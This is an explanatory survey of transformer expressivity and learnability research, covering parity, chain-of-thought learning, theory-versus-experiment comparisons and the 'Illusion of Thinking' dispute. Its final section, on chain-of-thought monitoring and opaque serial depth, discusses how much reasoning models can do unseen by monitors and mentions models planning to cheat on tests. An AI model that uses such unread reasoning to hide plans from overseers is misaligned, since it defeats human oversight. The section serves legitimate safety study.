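Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that every transformer that computes parity is fragile in this way once inputs are long enough. Their explanation uses average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no problem *f* on strings of *n* bits, this is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings:

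$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \#\{i : \text{flipping bit } i \text{ changes } f(x)\}.$$

Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so parity on *n* bits has average sensitivity *n*. Flipping a bit changes the majority only if the numbers of 0s and 1s are almost equal. About 16% of 101-bit strings have a majority of just one, and in those strings flipping any of the 51 majority bits changes the answer. Majority's average sensitivity is therefore about 8 for 101 bits, and about 0.8√*n* in general.

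Flipping one bit out of *n* usually changes an attention average by only about 1/*n*, so the model has to magnify this change to give a different answer. Large weights can do so, and so can layer normalisation, because it divides by the spread of a vector's numbers, which may be tiny. Hahn and Rofin prove that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \ \ge\ \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where *B* measures the magnification by layer normalisation, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all strings, *H* is the number of heads, and *C* depends on the size of the weights. For majority, the right-hand side stays small. For parity, it grows almost as fast as √*n*, so longer strings require larger weights or more magnification.

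A slight change to the weights can destroy strong magnification. Suppose the numbers in a vector have a spread of 0.001, so that layer normalisation multiplies differences by 1,000. If the change raises the spread to 0.01, the factor drops to 100, and a single bit may no longer affect the answer.

Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the model's output after a small random shift of the weights. For a model that answers +1 or −1, and whose vectors are long compared with its number of layers, sharpness on long inputs is at least about $as_n(f)/n$. This bound approaches 0 for majority but equals 1 for parity, the same squared change as if every output had become 0, halfway between the two answers. For parity, even a very small shift changes the output this much once the inputs are long enough.

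This also explains why models that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones. Training rarely reaches an exact solution, and any remaining error eventually makes the answers wrong as the strings grow. However, the theorem concerns the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. It also covers only two-way attention and doesn't give a length at which training should fail.

Transformers do learn parity on short strings. Hahn and Rofin trained models on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that the sharpness of successful parity models rose steadily with length. The sharpness of majority models was far lower and hardly rose. In the 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped suddenly, just as sharpness rose steeply.

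The preference for low sensitivity also affects how models answer on inputs they weren't trained on. Hahn and Rofin created random yes-or-no functions of ten bits and trained models on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the models' answers followed a less sensitive function than the true one.

### Parity of a hidden subset

Learning is hard for a different reason when only some of the bits count and the model has to find out which. Suppose the answer is the parity of the bits at 32 positions in a 64-bit string. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose those positions. Even a model that has found 31 of them does no better than chance, because the last bit can still flip the answer. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal from partial progress.

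Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) generalise this idea in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs in the input, give noticeable information about the answer. Finding the parity of *k* secret bits has globality degree *k*, provided *k* is at most half the input length.

"How Far Can Transformers Reason? The Globality Barrier and Inductive Scratchpad" conjectures that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do slightly better than chance on a task if and only if the task's globality stays constant as inputs grow. The conjecture assumes random initial weights and excludes some unusual input distributions.

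Parity of the whole string has very low globality, because the number of ones determines the answer. The conjecture therefore doesn't explain why parity is hard for transformers. This is compatible with Hahn and Rofin's result, since doing slightly better than chance is much easier than being right on all long strings.

Abbe and colleagues also study a version of reachability. Each graph is either two loops of *n* nodes each or a single loop of 2*n* nodes, and the model must decide whether two given nodes are connected. Any *n* − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least *n*. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training iterations for *n* = 7 or more, even though a graph with *n* = 7 has only 14 nodes. For a similar task with three loops, Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot do even slightly better than chance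 as *n* grows, but the general conjecture remains unproven.

### Learning from worked steps

Written steps can remove both obstacles. If a model writes the running parity after each bit, each parity depends only on the one before it and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that every step then has bounded sensitivity, and Abbe and colleagues show that the globality falls to 2. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits.

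In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) separate this benefit from any gain in expressivity. With suitable weights, the one-layer transformer they study can compute the parity of *k* secret bits in a single pass. But if it learns from final answers alone, it needs a number of examples exponential in *k* to do better than chance. The proof assumes that training goes through the data a fixed number of times and has too little memory to store enough examples.

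When the training text includes worked steps, the model can learn the parity task from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length. If the secret positions in 01010 are 1, 2 and 4, the text continues with the running parities 0, 1 and 0, each of which includes one more secret bit. Given the previous running parity, only one input position correlates with the next token, so the model can learn the secret positions one at a time.

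Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, arrange the steps as a tree that combines the secret bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. They train with teacher forcing, giving the model the correct earlier steps even when it would have written wrong ones. A single weight update is then enough to learn any secret subset. The model already has a fixed component that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so it only has to learn which positions to combine.

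In one experiment, models were trained on 100,000 examples of 64-bit strings with 32 secret bits. A model trained only on final answers did no better than chance. Neither did a model whose loss included the correct steps but which had to build on its own mistakes. Teacher forcing solved the problem, as did a method that filtered out uninformative steps.

Kim and Suzuki also prove that learning from answers alone is hard for methods that follow gradients averaged over the examples, if those gradients contain small errors chosen by an adversary. The difficulty comes from the training method, not from a lack of information in the examples. Each example gives a linear equation about which positions are secret, and Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving such equations, needs only about as many examples as there are bits.

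*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing trains a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of a whole string.

### How many examples steps can save

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, ask how many examples a learner needs in general. They consider a set of candidate generators, each of which maps a text to its next token. The learner has to find one that gives the right final answer after *T* steps. Let *V* be the set's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no outputs. For a given accuracy, and ignoring smaller terms, the number of examples that is enough grows in proportion to

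$$T \cdot V \ \text{ with answers only}, \qquad V \log T \ \text{ with full chains}.$$

For a chain of *T* = 1,000 steps, the base-2 logarithm of *T* is about 10. Full chains help because the same generator produces every token, so one chain of *T* steps contains *T* examples of what the generator does.

Some sets of generators need about *T* · *V* examples when the learner sees only answers, but not all do. If there are finitely many candidates, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, whether or not the learner sees the steps. A network with *N* weights of 16 bits each has at most $2^{16N}$ settings, so this limit is proportional to 16*N*, however long the chain. Seeing the steps can still save computing time, because finding a generator that fits all the final answers may be intractable even when fitting each step separately is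 easy.

These results assume that the training chains come from the generator to be learned, without errors or gaps, but human-written solutions often skip steps. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) instead base their bounds on chain-of-thought information, a quantity that reflects how much the steps help to distinguish the right candidate from wrong ones. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) notes that this quantity depends on the set of candidates.

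*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) use a stricter standard, in which one wrong token makes the whole chain wrong. They study whether, under this standard, learning to write a long chain takes more examples than learning to predict a single token.

### Learning steps from rewards

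In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own steps, so it doesn't need worked solutions. Training makes the chains of steps that earn a reward more likely. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer can learn all the steps for a hidden parity in one update if it gets a reward for each correct step. Developers often reward only the final answer, which gives the model much less information.

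Abbe and colleagues extend their negative result to this kind of situation, showing that room to write steps doesn't help with the three-loop task if nothing in training indicates what the steps should be. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that easier examples can change the outcome. In its task, the model receives two separate chains of *n* nodes and a starting node, and must find the last node of the chain that contains the starting node. The model, a one-layer transformer without softmax, is initially more likely to step forward than backward, but it often jumps to the other chain.

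If a fixed share of the training examples start within a few nodes of the end, a model rewarded for its final answer learns to step forward, and the training time is polynomial in *n*. It then also solves examples that start far from the end. If every example instead starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. On such a long walk, it almost certainly makes a jump that leaves it equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good.

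Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. They trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding correct final answers and the right output format, and tested it on puzzles of complexity 15.

| Complexity of the training puzzles | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| An even mix from 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| An even mix from 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

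The last model did well on puzzles harder than any in its reinforcement training. Very easy puzzles alone were not enough, however.

Models also stop learning from rewards once they always succeed, because every attempt then earns the same reward. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) first trained small transformers on worked steps for the cup problem with 32 even permutations. Reinforcement learning left the models unchanged once their accuracy was perfect, so the paper had to stop the training on worked steps early to study its effect.

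### Inputs longer than those in training

A model that has learned a task may still fail at length generalisation, which means solving inputs longer than any in its training data. Xinting Huang and colleagues proposed a general criterion for this in 2025, based on a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and subtract such counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Majority takes three lines:

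1. Count the ones up to the current position.
2. Count the zeros up to the current position.
3. Answer "yes" if the first count is larger.

Every C-RASP program can be compiled into a transformer, because attention can represent a count as an average. No C-RASP program computes parity. A program could check whether the number of ones is 1, 3 or 5, but it can't list every odd number because its length is fixed.

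Huang and colleagues prove that, under an idealised form of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program. The training procedure picks the simplest transformer, as measured by a penalty on its weights, that is correct on every input up to half of some maximum length. If the maximum is large enough, that transformer is also correct on every input up to the maximum. The theorem assumes that training finds this transformer, but gradient descent may not.

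Written steps don't guarantee length generalisation either. Abbe and colleagues trained a model to write out routes of 6 steps through a graph, and it failed on routes of 12 steps in graphs of the same size. It had learned the number of steps along with the method. When they restricted the model so that each new step could depend only on the question and the latest step, it handled the longer routes. With the same restriction, models trained to compute the parity of strings of up to 30 bits could do so for strings of 50 to 55 bits.

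### What further training can change

A learnability barrier depends on the initial weights, the data and the training method, so changing any of these may overcome it. Adding easier puzzles raised the Qwen model's accuracy after reinforcement learning from 52.9% to 96.2%. Without that experiment, 52.9% could have looked like the limit of what reinforcement learning could teach the model.

If training on the available data can't produce some ability, the trained model probably lacks it. But fine-tuning with worked steps or easier examples can reach weights that the original training didn't. The ability need not depend on written steps, since similar help taught London and Kanade's small models to use filler tokens.

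When softmax transformers with log precision fail to compute parity on long strings, this doesn't show that further training would fail too. An impossibility result would be stronger evidence because it would rule out success with any amount of training, but no such result covers parity for these transformers.

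## How well do the theories predict what models do?

Theories of transformers make different assumptions about attention, precision and training, so they often disagree about which problems should be hard. For example, theories built on hard attention rule out majority, while TC0 includes it. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) applied seven theories to the same 19 tasks and compared the predictions with what small transformers and large language models did.

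### From seven theories to predictions

Each theory needs a rule that sorts tasks into easy and hard ones.

| Theory | A task counts as easy if |
|---|---|
| Star-free | it is a star-free language, the kind that causal hard-attention transformers recognise |
| AC0 | constant-depth circuits can solve it without counting gates |
| TC0 | constant-depth circuits can solve it with counting gates |
| C-RASP | a fixed program that counts positions can solve it |
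| MPC | many small machines can solve it together in a fixed number of rounds |
| BAPO | a fixed amount of information about the first part of the input is enough, wherever the cut falls |
| Sensitivity | its average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input length |

Massively parallel computation (MPC) is a model of large computer clusters. It splits the input across many machines, each with far less memory than the whole input needs. In every round, each machine can do any computation on its own data and then exchanges a limited amount of data with the others. A round corresponds to a layer of attention.

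Altabaa and colleagues apply these rules without considering how closely each theory has been shown to describe transformers, which varies a lot. TC0 gives only an upper bound on what a transformer can do in a single pass, and C-RASP gives only a lower bound. BAPO has no proven relation to transformers. The sensitivity theory covers only yes-or-no functions of bits, and "easy" there means only that the theory gives no reason to expect difficulty.

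Some predictions were already in the literature. For others, Altabaa and colleagues had to prove new results, for example that no C-RASP program can do a simple kind of lookup. A few, such as the prediction from TC0 that reachability is hard, depend on conjectures.

A prediction can also depend on how a task is defined. For example, a fixed C-RASP program can return the symbol at a given position in a list if the position never exceeds some maximum, but no fixed C-RASP program can do this if the position can be anywhere in a growing list.

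### The tasks and the three experiments

Several of the tasks, such as parity, majority and reachability, are familiar. In the lookup tasks, the model receives a list and one or more positions, and has to output the symbol at a given position or a combination of the bits at two or three positions. In the hidden-bit tasks, the relevant positions are always the same but don't appear in the input, so the model has to learn them in training. In the bracket tasks, the model reads a correctly nested string and states, after each bracket, which symbols could legally come next.

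In hop induction, the model has to find the previous occurrence of the last symbol in a string and move one place to the right. In the string *d b a d c a*, the answer for one hop is *d*, because *d* follows the previous *a*. A second hop goes from that *d* back to the *d* at the start of the string, then one place right to *b*.

To compare tasks with different chances of a lucky guess, Altabaa and colleagues use normalised accuracy,

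$$\frac{a-b}{1-b},$$

where *a* is the share of correct answers and *b* is the share that the best constant answer would get right. Success means at least 90%. For a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, this requires 95% correct answers.

The first experiment trained a separate transformer for each task and input size, each with four layers and vectors of length 256. Input sizes ranged from *n* = 8 to 256 and training sets from 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random starts for each combination. A task counted as easy if any of these runs succeeded at *n* = 256.

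The second experiment tested length generalisation. Altabaa and colleagues trained each model on problem sizes from 8 to 32 and tested it on sizes up to 256. They tried nine positional encodings with each of three model sizes, because length generalisation depends strongly on how a model represents the positions of tokens. A single trained model had to succeed at every tested problem size.

The third experiment used five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples. The researchers switched reasoning off because the theories concern a single pass. They counted a task as easy if at least one model succeeded at *n* = 128.

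| Task | Theories that predict difficulty | Small models | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all (or any) bits are 1 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Star-free, AC0, BAPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parity | Star-free, AC0, C-RASP, Sensitivity | No | No | No |
| Looking up one symbol | Star-free, C-RASP | Yes | – | No |
| Whether all (or any) looked-up bits are 1 | Star-free, C-RASP | No | – | No |
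| Parity of looked-up bits | Star-free, C-RASP | No | – | No |
| Whether all (or any) hidden bits are 1 | None | Yes | Yes | – |
| Parity of hidden bits | None | Yes | Yes | – |
| Binary addition | Star-free, C-RASP, BAPO | No | No | No |
| One type of bracket, limited depth | None | Yes | No | No |
| One type of bracket, any depth | Star-free, AC0, BAPO | No | Yes | No |
| Two types of bracket, limited depth | None | Yes | No | No |
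| Two types of bracket, any depth | Star-free, AC0, C-RASP, BAPO | No | No | No |
| One-hop induction | C-RASP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-hop induction | C-RASP | No | No | No |
| Three-hop induction | C-RASP | No | No | No |
| Whether a link is in a list | Star-free, C-RASP | No | No | Yes |
| Reachability with one-way links | All that apply | No | No | No |
| Reachability with two-way links | All that apply | No | No | No |

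A "yes" can reflect very few successful runs. For the parity of hidden bits, at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each size from 64 upwards. Brackets of any depth look easier on longer inputs in the second experiment than in the first because the second included a search over many more designs. The difference comes from one run of one design, which had no positional encoding. No single positional encoding worked for every task.

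The predictions sometimes concern a slightly different task from the experiment. For binary addition, for example, the theories classify the problem of checking a proposed sum, but the models had to write the sum out.

### How often the theories were right

The last row of this table shows how a rule that calls every task hard would have done.

| Theory | Small models | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
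|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP made the best predictions of the theories that cover all the tasks, but on pretrained models it did worse than the rule in the last row. Only the two reachability tasks are hard under TC0, and the pretrained models failed both. They also solved only two of the 15 other tasks they attempted, all of which are possible under TC0.

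Across the theories too, predictions of difficulty were right more often than predictions of ease. For pretrained models, 38 of the 40 predictions of difficulty were right, but only 11 of the 69 predictions of ease. Much of this gap arises because these models failed nearly every task. The small models give a fairer comparison because they solved 8 of the 19 tasks. For them, 34 of the 40 predictions of difficulty and 47 of the 83 predictions of ease were right.

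A prediction that a task is easy holds only if the right weights exist, training finds them, and the model then applies the method reliably. If any of these conditions fails, a prediction that the task is hard comes true. Some theories also count too many tasks as easy. AC0 and TC0 count a task as easy merely because they don't rule it out. MPC doesn't limit the computation at each machine, and BAPO doesn't limit it on either side of the cut. Both count even the permutation problem as easy, although it probably lies outside TC0.

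The results for pretrained models may also become outdated quickly. None of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since followed ten chained lookups without writing out the steps.

### Correct predictions with the wrong explanation

Four theories correctly predict that small transformers fail at parity, but three of them attribute the failure to expressivity. The training results suggest that the obstacle is training instead. A network of this size has about three million weights, which is ample room to store the answers for all 256 strings of eight bits. Yet even with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data was only 50% to 59%. Hahn and Rofin did train transformers to compute parity on short strings, which is further evidence against the expressivity explanation. Altabaa and colleagues therefore regard sensitivity as the theory closest to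 the real cause.

Small models also failed to learn whether a given link appears in a list, as Star-free and C-RASP predict. Altabaa and colleagues then changed the training by putting the question before the list and labelling every link as a match or not, instead of labelling only the final answer. The models succeeded at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%, and one design generalised from 32 to 256. Putting the question first made the task somewhat easier, so the better labels may not account for all of the improvement, but a transformer of this size can clearly do the lookup.

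Similarly, in binary addition, accuracy on longer numbers still rose with more training data and varied widely between random starts. A limit on expressivity would not depend on the random start.

### Majority and one-hop induction

Star-free, AC0 and BAPO wrongly predicted that small models would fail at majority. The models learned the task and generalised to strings eight times as long as any in training. They couldn't have passed by looking at only a sample of the bits, because on long random strings the majority among 90% of the bits matches the majority of the whole string only about 90% of the time, and the test required 95%. Theories of hard attention leave out the averaging that softmax attention can do.

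The pretrained models still failed at majority on long strings, as the three theories predicted. But a limit of the architecture doesn't explain this failure well, because a four-layer transformer can do the task at twice the length. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that how text is cut into tokens, the training data and the training methods may matter more for large models than expressivity.

C-RASP was the only theory to predict that one-hop induction would be difficult. Its programs can move information between positions only by counting, so they can't select a position by its content, as real attention can. But small transformers learned the task, and 5 of the 27 designs generalised to the longest inputs.

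Altabaa and colleagues also prove that, to retrieve an item from a table with $2^m$ keys, a C-RASP program needs a size at least proportional to $2^m/m$, while a single softmax head needs a width proportional only to $m$.

The pretrained models failed on long strings even with one hop. This is surprising, because researchers have found attention circuits that do this kind of lookup in language models of many sizes. C-RASP correctly predicted the failure, but its explanation can't be right.

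### The same tasks with reasoning switched on

Altabaa and colleagues repeated the third experiment on GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort. The model solved most of the tasks up to *n* = 128, including parity and both kinds of reachability. The exceptions were binary addition, the bracket tasks and checking whether three looked-up bits are all 1.

The exceptions don't look like limits on expressivity. The bracket tasks required a list of legal symbols after every bracket, and Altabaa and colleagues think this answer format probably caused the failures. In binary addition, the models ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of the answers, depending on the format. Excluding those answers would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some sizes, but no task would have changed from hard to easy.

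### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A 2025 dispute concerned models that did have room to reason in writing. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of gradually increasing size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks this takes at least $2^N-1$ moves. The other puzzles involve swapping checkers, crossing a river and rearranging blocks.

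The Apple researchers tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. For the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was almost perfect with five disks but began to fail at about eight. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning than on smaller puzzles, although most were far below their token limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

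Shojaee and colleagues took this to suggest "a fundamental scaling limitation" in the models' thinking. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, went further and presented their paper as evidence that even the latest reasoning models cannot reason reliably beyond what they were trained on.

The theorems don't support the idea of a fundamental limit here. A transformer with enough written steps can simulate any program, and a very simple program solves the Tower of Hanoi. A token cap does limit the model, because it has to write out every move. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 disks take 82,000. The 64,000-token cap for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 therefore rules out 13 disks, but eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens.

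### Output length and unsolvable puzzles

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen (2025), whom 9to5Mac (2025) describes as a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Lawsen argued that the experiments had measured limits on output length. In an earlier version, he assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. After readers objected that models don't do this, he accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit. He now argues that models stop early to keep their answers short, and he cites one output containing this explanation.

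Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, also described the puzzles as growing until models run out of tokens. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and found that no answer was cut off. It concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models can write the method as a program, but not that they can carry it out themselves, since the computer that runs the program makes all the moves. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that having the method wasn't enough for models to carry it out.

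His objection to the river puzzle is more serious. Pairs of people must cross in a boat that holds three, and with six or more pairs there is no solution. Shojaee and colleagues counted every attempt at these impossible puzzles as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the mistake. But the mistake can't explain all the failures, because Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

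### Small errors over many moves

A model may know a method and still make occasional mistakes in carrying it out. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the Tower of Hanoi with probability

$$p^{\,2^N-1}.$$

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
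| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapses when a few disks are added, although each move is as reliable as before. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a similar explanation by asking models for only the first *c* moves with ten disks. It labelled the disks in random order so that models couldn't rely on a memorised solution. As *c* grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

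A constant error rate doesn't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues saw. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before the 50th move with 12 disks. If every move were equally reliable, the first mistake would come at about the same point on average, whatever the number of disks.

### Later attempts at the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Three of the puzzles (the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing and checkers) came from the Apple paper. Accuracy still dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, once the puzzles passed a certain size, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

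Utsho and colleagues assume that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so they take an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of superficial pattern matching. But the formula above, which also appears in their paper, produces an abrupt drop even for a model that follows the right algorithm with a constant rate of small errors. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and even a gradually declining curve has such a point.

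A system can produce long solutions if it keeps errors under control. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built around language models that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The result refutes the claim that systems based on language models can't get past a dozen disks, though it doesn't show that one model could write out the solution in a single chain of thought.

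## Can a model's architecture limit the reasoning it does not write down?

A model that solves hard problems by writing out steps leaves a record of its work, called a chain of thought. Developers oversee the model by having a person or a second model read this record for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. A model's monitorability is how well such a reader can tell what the model is doing.

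Monitoring would be more dependable if a model could do long reasoning only in writing. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is true of transformers, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument quantitative. A transformer can pass a result from its last layer back to its first only as a written token, so a computation with more consecutive steps than one pass allows must go through written text. If hard tasks need computations this long, a model can't do them without writing down part of its reasoning.

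The network's architecture forces long computations to pass through tokens, but the tasks people worry about may not need long computations, and people may not understand the tokens.

The TC0 bound also limits a single pass, but it gives no number for a model of a particular size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose one called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can run without passing through something people can read.

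### Counting operations

The simplest measure would be the number of layers, but it isn't clear what counts as one. Normalisation could be a layer of its own or part of another, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead. Their circuits have wires that carry numbers rather than bits, and a gate may do one of two things:

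- combine two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one;
- apply a function to one number, if the function consists of smooth pieces (strictly, pieces that a power series can describe).

Each gate adds 1 to the depth. Summing *n* numbers adds ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ to the depth, because the circuit can merge them in pairs, as with the cup instructions. All numbers have the same fixed number of bits, since otherwise one number could hold unlimited information.

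The depth of a network $f_\theta$ is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{length}(P),$$

where *C* ranges over circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights, and *P* over paths through the circuit. The size limit excludes huge lookup tables, which would make almost any computation look shallow.

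Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth by treating the writing of a whole answer as one circuit, with a copy of the network for each token. They mark some points in the circuit as readable, normally the prompt and every written token. For each readable point, they find the depth of the function that computes it from earlier readable points. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths. For an ordinary transformer, it is the depth of a single pass through the network, however long the chain of thought.

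The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |

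The total is 9. The network does 24 multiplications, but only three of them lie on any one path.

A different circuit might compute the same function in fewer levels, and finding the shallowest one is generally infeasible. The 9 is therefore an upper bound, as are all the figures below for real models.

### Depths of the Gemma 3 models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model they analysed, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole context of *T* tokens and have a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ *T*. Reading in the tokens, a final normalisation and the output add 48. With 32,768 tokens, the total is

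$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times (151 + 2 \times 15) + 48 = 4{,}490.$$

| Model | Layers | Depth for *T* tokens | Depth at maximum context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

Context length hardly matters. Doubling it adds 20 operations to the largest model's depth, or less than 0.2%.

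Calculating a bound by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that derives one from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses some shortcuts.

They also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Its depth came to 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But their test model had only 28 layers, against Gemma's 48, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. Later figures from the program show a greater depth for the Gemma 4 26B model, which uses experts (21,235), than for the 31B model, which doesn't (13,750).

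### Architectures with other routes for information

The measure is more useful for comparing types of architecture, where the differences are far larger. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width, *T* the number of tokens and *K* the number of reasoning steps before the answer.

| Architecture | What carries results onward unread | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing beyond a single pass | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
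| Recurrent network | A state handed from each token to the next | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent reasoning | Vectors fed back to the first layer instead of tokens | *KL*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | Nothing beyond one round of revision | That of a single pass |
| Memory made of stored vectors | Everything earlier runs have put into the memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

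Latent reasoning replaces the written chain of thought with vectors. COCONUT, a design from Meta, uses the network's final vector as the next input, without choosing a token. If people can't read those vectors, 1,000 steps have 1,000 times the opaque depth of one pass.

The figure for recurrent networks is also an upper bound, and some designs fall far below it. Mamba, for example, normally passes a hidden state from one token to the next, but its update rule is simple enough that a circuit can compute all the states in parallel. Mamba's depth is therefore only moderately greater than a transformer's, even when the software runs it one token at a time.

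### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1 times

Text diffusion models start with a block of random tokens and revise the entire block repeatedly until it settles, rather than writing from left to right. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind built from Gemma 4 26B, passes both the current draft of tokens and a vector for each position from one round to the next. People can't read the vectors directly.

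The depth of this model depends almost entirely on whether these intermediate states count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the depth under both assumptions for a context of about 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
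| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

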